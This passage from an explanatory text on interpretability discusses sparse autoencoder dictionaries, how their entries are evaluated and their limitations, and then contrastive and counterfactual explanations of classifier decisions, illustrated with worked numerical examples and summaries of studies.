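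Some layers may not need a learned dictionary to be described sparsely. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one kind of neuron in language models gives descriptions as sparse as those from a learned dictionary. But a computation with only a few neurons can still be hard to understand if people can't interpret each one.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

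A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a layer's activation vectors to find directions like the one for cars. These directions are the entries of its dictionary. An encoder computes the strength of every entry, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the vector:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the original vector, z is the list of strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of the table D are the dictionary entries, and training also determines the table E and the offsets b and c. In the basic version, training makes this loss as small as possible over many vectors:

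L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Each entry usually has a fixed length of 1, since the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the entries longer and the strengths smaller.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions for cats, foxes and cars, and b is zero. The SAE can rebuild (1.2, 1.6) exactly from the car direction alone, with a strength of 2, or from the cat and fox directions, with strengths that add up to 2.8, so the penalty favours the car direction.

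The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If the car entry has strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the strength is 1.8 instead of 2, and the rebuilt vector is (1.08, 1.44).

A top-k rule avoids this by keeping the K largest strengths and setting the others to zero, without any penalty. If the encoder computes each strength as the dot product of the vector and the entry, the cat, fox and car entries have strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2. With K = 1, only the car remains, and the reconstruction is exact.

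SAEs usually have many more dictionary entries than the layer has units. For the ResNet layer with 256 channels, a dictionary 16 times as large would have 4,096 entries. The encoder and decoder would together contain 2,097,152 weights, more than three times as many as the layer itself.

### Describing an entry and testing the description

Dictionary entries have no labels, so researchers interpret them as they do units, by looking at the examples that activate them most or by building an image for their direction. The strongest examples can again be misleading. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted entries into five groups by their accuracy in an interpretability test. In the best group, accuracy was high for both strong and weak activations, but in the other groups it dropped sharply as activations got weaker.

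Because people can't study thousands of entries one by one, researchers often let language models write and test the descriptions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted such a procedure from language to vision:

1. Train an SAE on the activation vectors of small patches of photographs.
2. Divide each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid and have a model write a caption for each part.
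3. For one entry, find the ten photographs that activate it most.
4. Show a language model the captions and activations from five of them, and ask it to describe what activates the entry.
5. Give a language model this description and the captions from the other five photographs and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activations.
6. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

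The entry's description score is the correlation between the predictions and the activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if the predictions are no better than random.

One entry, which the language model described as responding mainly to green vegetation, scored 0.76. The description doesn't mention the sky, although one of the captions the model was given described a blue sky with white clouds, where the activation was 6, compared with 5 for a grassy field. The model also predicted activations of 9 for several patches where the true value was 5. The score is a correlation, so it doesn't reflect this kind of error; doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. A high score can therefore accompany an incomplete description and inaccurate predictions.

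To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to do the same tasks for two entries, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. They excluded people who gave no usable description, which left 16. Most correctly identified the branches and the water. Their average scores were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model.

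Across 14 photographs, the model's scores and people's scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87, so photographs on which the model predicted well also tended to be easier for people. The study tested only two dictionary entries, both quite clear, so it can't show whether the score would rank a whole dictionary as people would.

The captions at least contain useful information, since the average score in one set-up fell from 0.35 to −0.01 when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them among the patches. But captions lose visual detail, so a low score may result from the captions rather than the entry.

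### Evidence that dictionary entries are easier to interpret

Some of the strongest evidence for sparse codes comes from word vectors, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues that compared a sparse code with a dense one. The two predicted people's behaviour and brain activity about equally well, but in a test of interpretability, precision was 92 per cent for the sparse code and 46 per cent for the dense one. The sparse code also allowed no negative numbers, which may have contributed to the difference.

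Evidence from vision similarly suggests that single neurons are not the best things to interpret. In a user study of AlexNet, an early image classifier, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* found that the most important principal components were more interpretable than the most important neurons. Principal components, the directions in which activation vectors vary most, don't form a sparse code, so this result supports looking at combinations of neurons but not sparsity in particular.

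*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared neurons in CLIP with SAE entries. Its monosemanticity score uses another vision model to measure how similar the images that activate a unit are. The highest neuron score was 0.01 in each layer. The highest score for an SAE entry was between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many entries as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

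The researchers checked the score with 71 people, who looked at pairs of image sets and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority choice agreed with the score in 79 per cent of cases. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two scores were almost equal and 94 per cent when they were very different.

This is good evidence that the score reflects something people can see, but the gap between neurons and SAE entries probably exaggerates the benefit. The score rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If a neuron's activations range from −3 to 3, an image with an activation of 0 gets a weight of 0.5. The score then mostly measures how similar ordinary images are, even if the neuron's top images all show the same thing. An SAE entry is exactly zero for most images, so those images don't count. The highest scores also don't show what a typical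 entry is like.

Chiaburu and colleagues used their description score to compare SAE entries with the original units of DINOv2. In the final layer, the entries averaged 0.35 and the units 0.28. The entries also scored higher in three earlier layers, though only barely in one. But in those earlier layers, the researchers had to leave out 127 to 181 of the original units because their predictions and activations were all zero.

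Colin and colleagues found that participants could also predict where dictionary entries would appear in new photographs. Their descriptions matched the images better than chance, with similarity scores of 0.25 to 0.27 compared with 0.19 for mismatched pairs. But the study didn't test neurons for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the SAEs helped. It also tested only the entries that mattered most for the models' predictions, which may be easier or harder to understand than the rest.

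### Quality measures that don't agree

Researchers often judge an SAE by easily computed measures, such as how sparse it is or how well it rebuilds the vectors. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether these measures are related to the description score. They trained three types of SAE, each on three vision models and three photo collections, which made 27 SAEs with 12,288 entries each. The averages for the three types were:

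| Type of SAE | Share of entries active | Variance explained | Monosemanticity score | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 50% | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-k rule | 20% | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Matching pursuit adds one entry at a time, choosing the one that best fits what is still missing. It was the sparsest type of SAE and had the highest description score, but the least sparse type came second. Across the 27 SAEs, the description score did not correlate strongly with sparsity, reconstruction or any other measure.

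Three pairs of the established measures correlated, so Chiaburu and colleagues' conclusion that these measures don't correlate with each other is slightly too strong. Sparser SAEs had entries closer to real activation vectors, as expected. Entries were also more similar to each other in sparser SAEs and in SAEs whose entries were closer to real vectors. Both relations were the opposite of what the researchers expected.

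Most of these SAEs were also not sparse in any useful sense. Those with the top-k rule had about 2,458 active entries per patch, and those with the sparsity penalty had about 6,144. The original activation vectors had only 768 numbers, or 384 for DINOv2. The experiment therefore gives little information about how interpretable these two types of SAE are when only a few dozen entries are active.

The low monosemanticity scores may be partly due to the formula. Suppose an entry is fully active for 1 per cent of the images, all nearly identical, and inactive for the rest. Only about one pair in 10,000 then has any weight. The score is near 1 if the formula divides by the total weight of the pairs, but about 0.0001 if it divides by the number of pairs.

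Both papers print the formula that divides by the total number of pairs. The CLIP study can't have got scores of 1.00 from it, since every unit has at least one image with a weight of zero, so it probably divided by the total weight. If Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula, their score is automatically lower for sparse entries. This would explain why it was always lowest for the sparsest type, and would make its lack of agreement with the description score less surprising.

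### Comparing entries with concepts that people have marked

Another approach is to compare dictionary entries with concepts that people have already marked in photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this with photographs of birds and everyday scenes, using SAEs with 128 to 4,096 entries trained on activation vectors from CLIP and DINOv2.

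They measured the match between an entry and a concept with the F₁ score, which combines precision (the share of the entry's photographs that show the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's photographs that activate the entry):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 80 photographs show a striped belly, and an entry is active in 50 photographs, 40 of which show a striped belly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F₁ score is 0.62. Another entry might be active in 30 other photographs, 24 of which show a striped belly. Together, the two entries have a precision and a recall of 0.8, so their F₁ score is also 0.8.

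A dictionary may split one concept among several entries, such as one for stripes and one for bellies, so a reader who looks at either entry alone would miss the concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore allowed up to three entries per concept, which consistently gave better matches than a single entry.

A good match can still be a coincidence if, for example, birds with striped bellies usually sit on reeds. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differed in only one respect, such as whether the belly was solid or striped. If the matching entries were active in 10 of 100 original photographs and 60 of the edited ones, the change would be 0.5. The final score is also higher if entries switch off when their concept disappears.

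This score was clearly positive for trained SAEs and close to zero for an untrained one, so training does produce entries that respond to recognisable concepts. The popular monosemanticity score did not show this, since it hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activations.

Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes work best. For one type of SAE trained on birds, matches with the marked concepts improved up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. On the bird photographs, all the SAEs matched the concepts much less well than simple classifiers trained for each concept on the same activation vectors. The vectors therefore contained information about these concepts that the dictionary entries didn't separate.

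As with Network Dissection, an entry counts as a failure if it responds to something nobody has labelled, even if people could easily learn to recognise that thing.

### Dictionaries with random directions

If trained dictionary entries are meaningful, they should do much better than random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed random and the SAE learned only when to use them. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

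The description score was based on a simpler prediction, in which a language model read a description of an entry and predicted which of 100 texts activated it. For one type of SAE, the model was right 90 per cent of the time with a fully trained dictionary and 88 per cent with the one whose directions could move only slightly. Descriptions can therefore score almost as well even if the directions stay close to random ones.

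But this dictionary was only partly random. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular to any given feature, this is a large change. The SAE also learned, with no such constraint, when each entry should be active, which is what the descriptions are about.

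Stricter restrictions had a larger effect. For another type of SAE, the fully trained dictionary explained 85 per cent of the variation in the activations, the one that could move only slightly explained 79 per cent, and the completely random one explained 58 per cent. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 per cent of the entries had description scores above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

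They also made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, which used the plain top-k rule, recovered 43 per cent. When all the directions were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others found only three of the 3,200.

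These artificial vectors follow the superposition hypothesis exactly, so the SAEs failed even in a case that suits them. A real layer may have fewer features or a different structure, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild most of a vector without finding the features that produced it.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

The dictionary also depends on chance, because training starts from random numbers that depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of a language model and changed only the seed. In one case, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30 per cent of their features. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete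 list of the features the network really uses.

The features that recur tend to be the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that these stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial properties of the text.

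Gerasimov and colleagues found that groups of unstable features often cover the same range of activations in every run but divide it differently, so even these features aren't simply noise. For example, one dictionary might describe fur colour with entries for brown and grey, and another with entries for dark and light, and both could be accurate.

Entries with similar directions in two dictionaries aren't necessarily similar features, since they may be active in different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing an entry from a vision model's activations with those of removing its closest match from a dictionary trained with another seed. The two removals changed the model's output in nearly the same way for 12 to 70 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, layer and size of the dictionary.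 With random directions, none of the pairs passed this test. Many entries therefore have reproducible effects, but a researcher can't assume that any particular entry does.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even an SAE with good dictionary entries doesn't describe everything in an activation vector. Li's SAEs for one layer of DINOv2 left 10.5 per cent of the variance unexplained. Variance is a squared quantity, so the unexplained part is typically about a third as long as the activation vector's deviation from the average (√0.105 ≈ 0.32). The later layers of the network still receive this part.

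As with the groups from matrix factorisation, a small missing part can matter a lot. Suppose the activations are (1.36, 1.48) and the SAE describes them as a car with a strength of 2, which gives (1.2, 1.6). The remainder is (0.16, −0.12), only 1 per cent of the total squared activation. But if a unit in the next layer has weights of 4 and −3, its input from the rebuilt vector is 4 × 1.2 − 3 × 1.6 = 0. Its input from the remainder is 4 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.12 = 1, so the unit's entire response comes from the part that the SAE leaves out.

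Some kinds of feature may also be missing more often than others. Leaving a rare feature out of the dictionary adds little to an SAE's average error, so training does little to include it. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the SAEs mostly missed the rare directions. The dictionary may therefore omit the features someone needs to understand how a network treats unusual photographs.

Allowing more active entries reduces the error but makes the description longer. In Li's DINOv2 layer, on average 552 of the 6,144 entries were active for each patch. The original vector had 768 numbers, so the sparse description was only about 28% shorter.

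### A short description in a large vocabulary

Colin and colleagues used much sparser SAEs, with only 38 active entries per patch. Most of the models divided a photograph into 196 patches, so a full description could still contain 7,448 terms, though many would probably be repeats. This is far fewer than the 150,528 activations in the layer, but far more than the five factors that *LEMON* considers reasonable.

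The reader also has to know what the terms mean. Most of these dictionaries had 7,680 entries, so a reader who spent one minute on the example photographs for each would need 128 hours to learn them all. Identifying one of 7,680 entries also takes about 13 yes-or-no answers, compared with 8 for one of 256 channels. Measures of description length account for this difference.

A reader can understand one decision without learning the whole dictionary of features. For each photograph, Colin and colleagues selected the three features that mattered most for the model's prediction, so a reader could look up only those. But like LIME, this method selects the largest contributions, so it can miss many small ones that matter together.

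A reader has more reason to learn the dictionary if its entries are useful for every photograph and every later study. Matrix factorisation finds groups that are specific to one photograph, whereas an SAE uses the same entries for all of them. But many of those entries may change if researchers retrain the SAE with another seed. In Paulo and Belrose's example, only 30 per cent of the old dictionary's features appear in the new one.

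## Contrastive explanations of why one result and not another

A contrastive explanation shortens an answer by narrowing the question, whereas a sparse explanation does so by dropping small factors or using a richer vocabulary. Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "husky" may want to know why it chose "husky" rather than "wolf". Researchers call the alternative, here "wolf", the foil. The explanation can then leave out anything that supports both labels equally.

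### Citing a difference between causes

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in an influential paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history that led to Q not happening.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates contrastive explanation with paresis, a disease that results from untreated syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones didn't, this explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. If both had syphilis, it doesn't explain the difference, although it is still a cause of Smith's paresis. The foil also determines which cause to cite. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India has a famine and another country with a drought doesn't. India's lack of food reserves might explain that.

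Lipton developed his account partly in response to David Lewis, who held that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing an invitation from Monash, which would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. It would fail Lipton's own condition, because the Oxford invitation would correspond to it.

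A foil also makes the question more specific. Johnson could have lost a race in countless ways, so it is hard to say what would have been different if he had. Asking why he won rather than Christie limits the possibilities and sets aside everything the two runners had in common, even if the person asking doesn't know what those things are.

Lipton gives the example of a car that emits thick black smoke. A complete explanation would include many causes that also keep the car running, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to identify the fault. A full list of a network's weights and activations has the same drawback as the complete explanation.

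*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who questions whether all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could deal with them even if they were. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations for AI for a practical reason: whether or not Ruben is right, explaining one case is simpler than explaining how a whole model works.

One question Lipton leaves open is what an explanation should include when P and Q differ in several ways, especially when those differences work against each other. This is the normal situation in a neural network.

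### Husky or wolf

Suppose a layer with four channels has the activations (4, 3, 2, 1), and the network computes the scores for "husky" and "wolf" as weighted sums of them:

| Channel | Activation | Husky weight | Wolf weight | Added to husky score | Added to wolf score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
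| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | | | | 13 | 12 | +1 |

A sparse explanation that kept the two largest contributions would name channels 1 and 2, which provide 11 of the 13 points for "husky". But they also provide 11 points for "wolf", so they don't help explain the choice between the two classes. The contrastive explanation has only two terms, +2 from channel 3 and −1 from channel 4.

This shorter account is exact because, when softmax converts scores into probabilities, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. If the score for "husky" is 1 higher than the score for "wolf", "husky" is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, whatever the scores of the other classes.

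However, the contrast no longer explains why both scores are high. If channel 1 responds to pointed ears and channel 2 to thick fur, a reader won't learn that the network relied on either. These channels may matter a great deal for another foil. Suppose "tabby cat" has weights (0, 1, 1, 1) and so scores 6. "Husky" then leads "tabby cat" by 7, with +8 from channel 1 and −1 from channel 4. Channel 3, the main reason for choosing "husky" over "wolf", makes no difference here. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 possible foils for every label, and each may need a different explanation.

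An explanation that leaves out opposing differences can mislead. In the example, mentioning only channel 3 would make the lead look twice as large as it is and hide the fact that something in the photograph favoured "wolf".

Unlike in this example, two classes in a trained network hardly ever have exactly the same weight for a channel. If the weights are 1.02 and 0.98, an activation of 3 leaves a difference of 0.12, and hundreds of such differences could add up to more than a few large terms. The list of differences may then need shortening too, which again risks dropping many small factors that matter together. The contrast also covers only the last step of the computation, so it doesn't explain why channel 3 responded more strongly than channel 4, which depends on earlier layers.

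### When nobody states the foil

Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) introduced many AI researchers to this literature. Miller concludes from work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that people ask for explanations with a particular alternative, or foil, in mind. They rarely expect a complete list of causes, and they select a few in a biased way. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller co-wrote, adds Lipton's point that one can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event, because only the difference between the two cases matters.

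But people often leave the foil unstated. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and supposedly replied that that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

To find out how people infer the foil, Besch and Gerstenberg showed 200 people 15 short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why. One group of participants chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind, such as Sally turning on the air conditioning. The other groups saw the same scenarios but answered different questions:

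| Question | Correlation with the chosen foils |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (asked before the event) | 0.58 |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people look for the foil in light of what happened. In one version of the scenario, another person, Frank, wants cooler air, so a reader might expect him to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader is more likely to think of something else Sally could have done.

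The correlation may be high partly because asking participants what could have happened instead is close to asking them for a foil. They also chose from three prepared alternatives, while someone answering a real question has to think of the alternatives.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, and those of two much smaller models in 6 and 5. Random choices would match in about 5. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, and newer models have since replaced them, so the results may underestimate what current systems can do.

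If a system guesses the wrong foil, its explanation can be correct but answer a different question from the one the user asked. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that users of chatbots may have to state the foil. Users of an image classifier can do this easily by picking the foil from the list of classes.

### The smallest change that gives another result

Subtracting one score from another requires access to the inside of the network. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a method that works without this access and produces explanations such as "If your income had been £3,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan." The paper discusses how such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

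To find the counterfactual input x′, a search makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, f is the program's output, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The factor λ sets how much reaching the desired output matters.

In the husky example, the lead of "husky" is the activation of channel 3 minus that of channel 4, or 2 − 1 = 1. Suppose the search can change these two activations and aims for a lead of −1, which would make "wolf" the winner. If d is the total change t, the sum is λ(2 − t)² + t. With λ = 0.5, the sum is smallest at t = 1, which gives only a tie. With λ = 1, it is smallest at t = 1.5, and "wolf" leads by 0.5. The search therefore has to increase λ until the result changes. There are also many equally good solutions, since lowering channel 3 by 1.5 gives the same sum as raising channel 4 by 1.5.

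The distance measures how large a change is, but not whether the change could happen. The smallest change that would get someone a loan might be to become five years younger. The smallest change to a photograph that changes the result may produce an adversarial example, whose faint changes don't show a person what distinguishes a husky from a wolf. Changing activations directly doesn't solve the problem, because there may be no photograph that produces the new activations.

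*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar et al., 2018) adds the idea that an explanation should mention what is absent. It uses two terms from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a factor whose presence is just enough to justify the result, and a pertinent negative is a factor whose absence is necessary for it. For example, if a patient has a cough and a fever but no chills or sputum, a doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. The chills and sputum are pertinent negatives.

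For an image, the method looks for a small addition that changes the label. It minimises the sum of the original class's remaining lead over the other classes, the size of the addition, and the error an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds the new image. The autoencoder learns from real examples, so a large error suggests the image is unnatural. For example, closing the open top of a handwritten 4 may turn it into a 9, so the missing line is a pertinent negative for 4.

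In the husky example, the pertinent negative is an increase of slightly more than 1 in channel 4. If "husky" and "wolf" are the only classes, a very small activation in channel 3 is enough for the pertinent positive, because the activations (0, 0, 0.1, 0) give scores of 0.1 for "husky" and 0 for "wolf". This is a valid minimum, but it corresponds to a photograph in which the network detects almost nothing. The autoencoder is supposed to rule out such cases, so the explanation depends partly on what another model has learned about natural images, as it does with the generators used in feature visualisation.

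The search for a pertinent negative stops at whichever class is easiest to reach. Someone who asks why a dog was not classified as a wolf may therefore get an explanation of why it was not classified as a malamute. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, so the same algorithms work for both. It also adapts methods for finding plausible counterfactuals so that they can find pertinent positives.

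### Minimal contrasts in logic

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, give exact definitions of contrastive explanations for classifiers made of logical rules. They want an explanation to answer both "Why P?" and "Why not Q?" in a similar form, partly because of Lipton's condition. Their explanations have three parts: the reason for the actual result, the corresponding reason for the foil, and whatever the two cases share. The explanation must be as short as possible, counting every mention of a property. If several are equally short, they choose the one with the longest shared part.

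Geibinger and colleagues define two ways of explaining why a bird is a pelican rather than a seagull. The bird in their example is large and has a pouch under its beak, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. One rule classifies a bird as a pelican if it has a pouch. Another classifies it as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a white body with webbed feet or a grey wing.

The first selects the shortest reasons. "It has a pouch" mentions one property and "no pouch, small, grey wing" mentions three, for a total of four. Replacing the grey wing with the white body and webbed feet would raise the total to five. The shortest explanation therefore includes a grey wing, although this bird would count as a seagull without one if it were small and had no pouch.

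The second way is to start with the full description of the bird and find the smallest change that would make it a seagull. The bird would be a seagull if it were small and had no pouch, which changes two properties instead of three. Minimising the length of the reasons can therefore give a different answer from minimising the change to the bird, and only the latter gives a counterfactual in the usual sense.

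Neither version requires the alternative bird to exist. Its description only has to be free of contradictions, so it may combine properties that never occur together. Someone could add rules to exclude such birds, but would have to know those rules in advance. The calculations can also become very hard as the number of rules grows. A neural network doesn't come with a short list of rules, so someone would first have to extract one that is faithful to the network.

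Geibinger and colleagues also cover questions about two real cases, such as why two applicants with similar backgrounds received different credit ratings. This comparison doesn't require an invented case.

### Contrast applied to hidden features

A contrastive question can also ask what in one photograph activates a hidden feature that is inactive for a similar photograph. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied this for the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The photographs that most activated one entry showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the entry could also have responded to the position of the tail or to birds in flight.

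To separate such possibilities, Gu and colleagues change the entry's strength and turn the result back into an image:

1. Find the patches of a photograph where the entry is most active, taking at least four patches and enough of them to cover 80 per cent of its total activation.
2. In these patches, multiply the entry's strength by a factor γ, which is below 1 to weaken it and above 1 to strengthen it.
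3. Run the changed activation vectors through the rest of the network.
4. Use a decoder, a separate network trained to rebuild images from such vectors, to produce an image.
5. Compare the images for different values of γ.

If h is the activation vector of a patch, z the entry's strength and w its direction, the new vector is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

In the earlier example of the vector (1.36, 1.48), setting γ = 0 removes the car's contribution, (1.2, 1.6), and leaves the remainder (0.16, −0.12), which the SAE doesn't describe. Gu and colleagues keep this remainder so that the SAE's own errors don't show up as changes in the image.

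Strengthening the entry with the pale tails made the tail brighter and whiter, which suggests that the entry responds to white tail feathers rather than to posture or flight.

Gu and colleagues tested such images with a version of the standard test, in which an evaluator has to say which of two new photographs activates an entry more. The two photographs were similar overall but differed strongly in the entry's activation. The evaluator was a model, GPT-5.6-Terra, not a person. Its accuracy for entries from the vision model DINOv3 was as follows, with NABirds as a collection of bird photographs:

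| Explanation given to the evaluator | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| High activation, plus changed images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| High and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| High and low activation, plus changed images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Most of the benefit came from a simple contrast with ordinary photographs that had low activation, which raised accuracy on the birds by 6.7 points. Adding the changed images, a more elaborate method, raised it by another 1.8. Some of the benefit of contrasting real photographs may come from elimination, which Colin and colleagues found in people, though choosing two similar photographs should make elimination harder.

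Across four photo collections and two vision models, adding the changed images to the high and low examples raised accuracy in seven of eight cases, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. If each case used all 1,000 entries with five pairs of photographs, the standard error of each accuracy would be at least 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance.

On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding the changed images to the high examples lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the right photograph easier to identify even without the changed images. That explains why there was less to gain, but not why accuracy fell. The changed images may have drawn attention to something irrelevant.

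The images can also be misleading. Gu and colleagues found that the changes moved an entry's activation in the intended direction in only 64.4 per cent of cases. A reader who sees a tail become whiter would assume that the entry has become more active, which may be false.

Results were better for a second kind of entry, which describes the whole image instead of one patch. The decoder can't display such an entry directly, so Gu and colleagues traced it back to the patch entries that influence it and changed those together. The change then went in the right direction in 87 per cent of cases. But they had to change at least 32 patch entries to control the image-level entry more selectively than a simpler method that followed the gradient, and the visible change kept growing up to about 128 entries. The pictures make the contrast easy to see, but a list of the patch entries behind it would be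 too long for most readers.

These figures don't measure how well people would do. Unlike people, a language model doesn't get tired when comparing images, and it may detect details that people miss or fail to detect things that people find obvious.

### What people make of contrastive explanations

If people naturally think in contrasts, they may prefer contrastive explanations. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. They asked 698 people to imagine a decision by an AI system, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Each participant read one scenario and ranked six written explanations. One listed all the factors behind the decision. Three were contrastive and compared the person with someone who had received the opposite result, with their own earlier situation, or with a hypothetical version of themselves.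 The last two described similar people with the same result.

The complete explanation came first on every measure, including how understandable, useful and trustworthy people found it. The main exception was the refused loan, where people preferred to read what would have got them the loan or how they differed from a successful applicant. For a delayed car journey, a comparison with an ordinary day did about as well as the complete explanation.

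In these scenarios, a complete explanation was still a short text about a few familiar factors, so the result doesn't suggest that people would want all 256 channels of a layer. Participants also saw all six explanations together, which may have made the shorter ones look incomplete. They gave opinions about imaginary decisions instead of predicting what a system would do. Some said they preferred an explanation because it mentioned a factor they already considered important, such as income, but judging explanations by plausibility can favour an unfaithful one.

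Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation lists six factors, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague with a coffee machine was out, and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. An explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two factors, that its own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it. The other four apply to both cards, so the explanation leaves them out, like channels 1 and 2 in the husky example.

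Winikoff also compared full and contrastive explanations for 1,000 randomly generated agents. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the typical length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant. The program can identify exactly which factors the two actions share because these agents have a clear tree of goals and options, which nobody has for an image classifier.

In an online study, Winikoff gave people full explanations, contrastive explanations or none for the actions of a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. When participants compared the two types directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios, the full one in two, and neither clearly in the other two. People who received contrastive explanations didn't rate them higher in quality, and reported better understanding in only one scenario (p = 0.04),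 which could be due to chance given that there were six tests.

The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the group with full explanations, with median scores of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 compared with 3.0 and 3.17. But people given no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either group's. The contrastive explanations may therefore have avoided a loss of trust caused by full explanations, rather than increased trust. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were also less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. The study didn't test whether contrastive explanations would help people notice an error, which matters because trust is useful only if the system deserves it.

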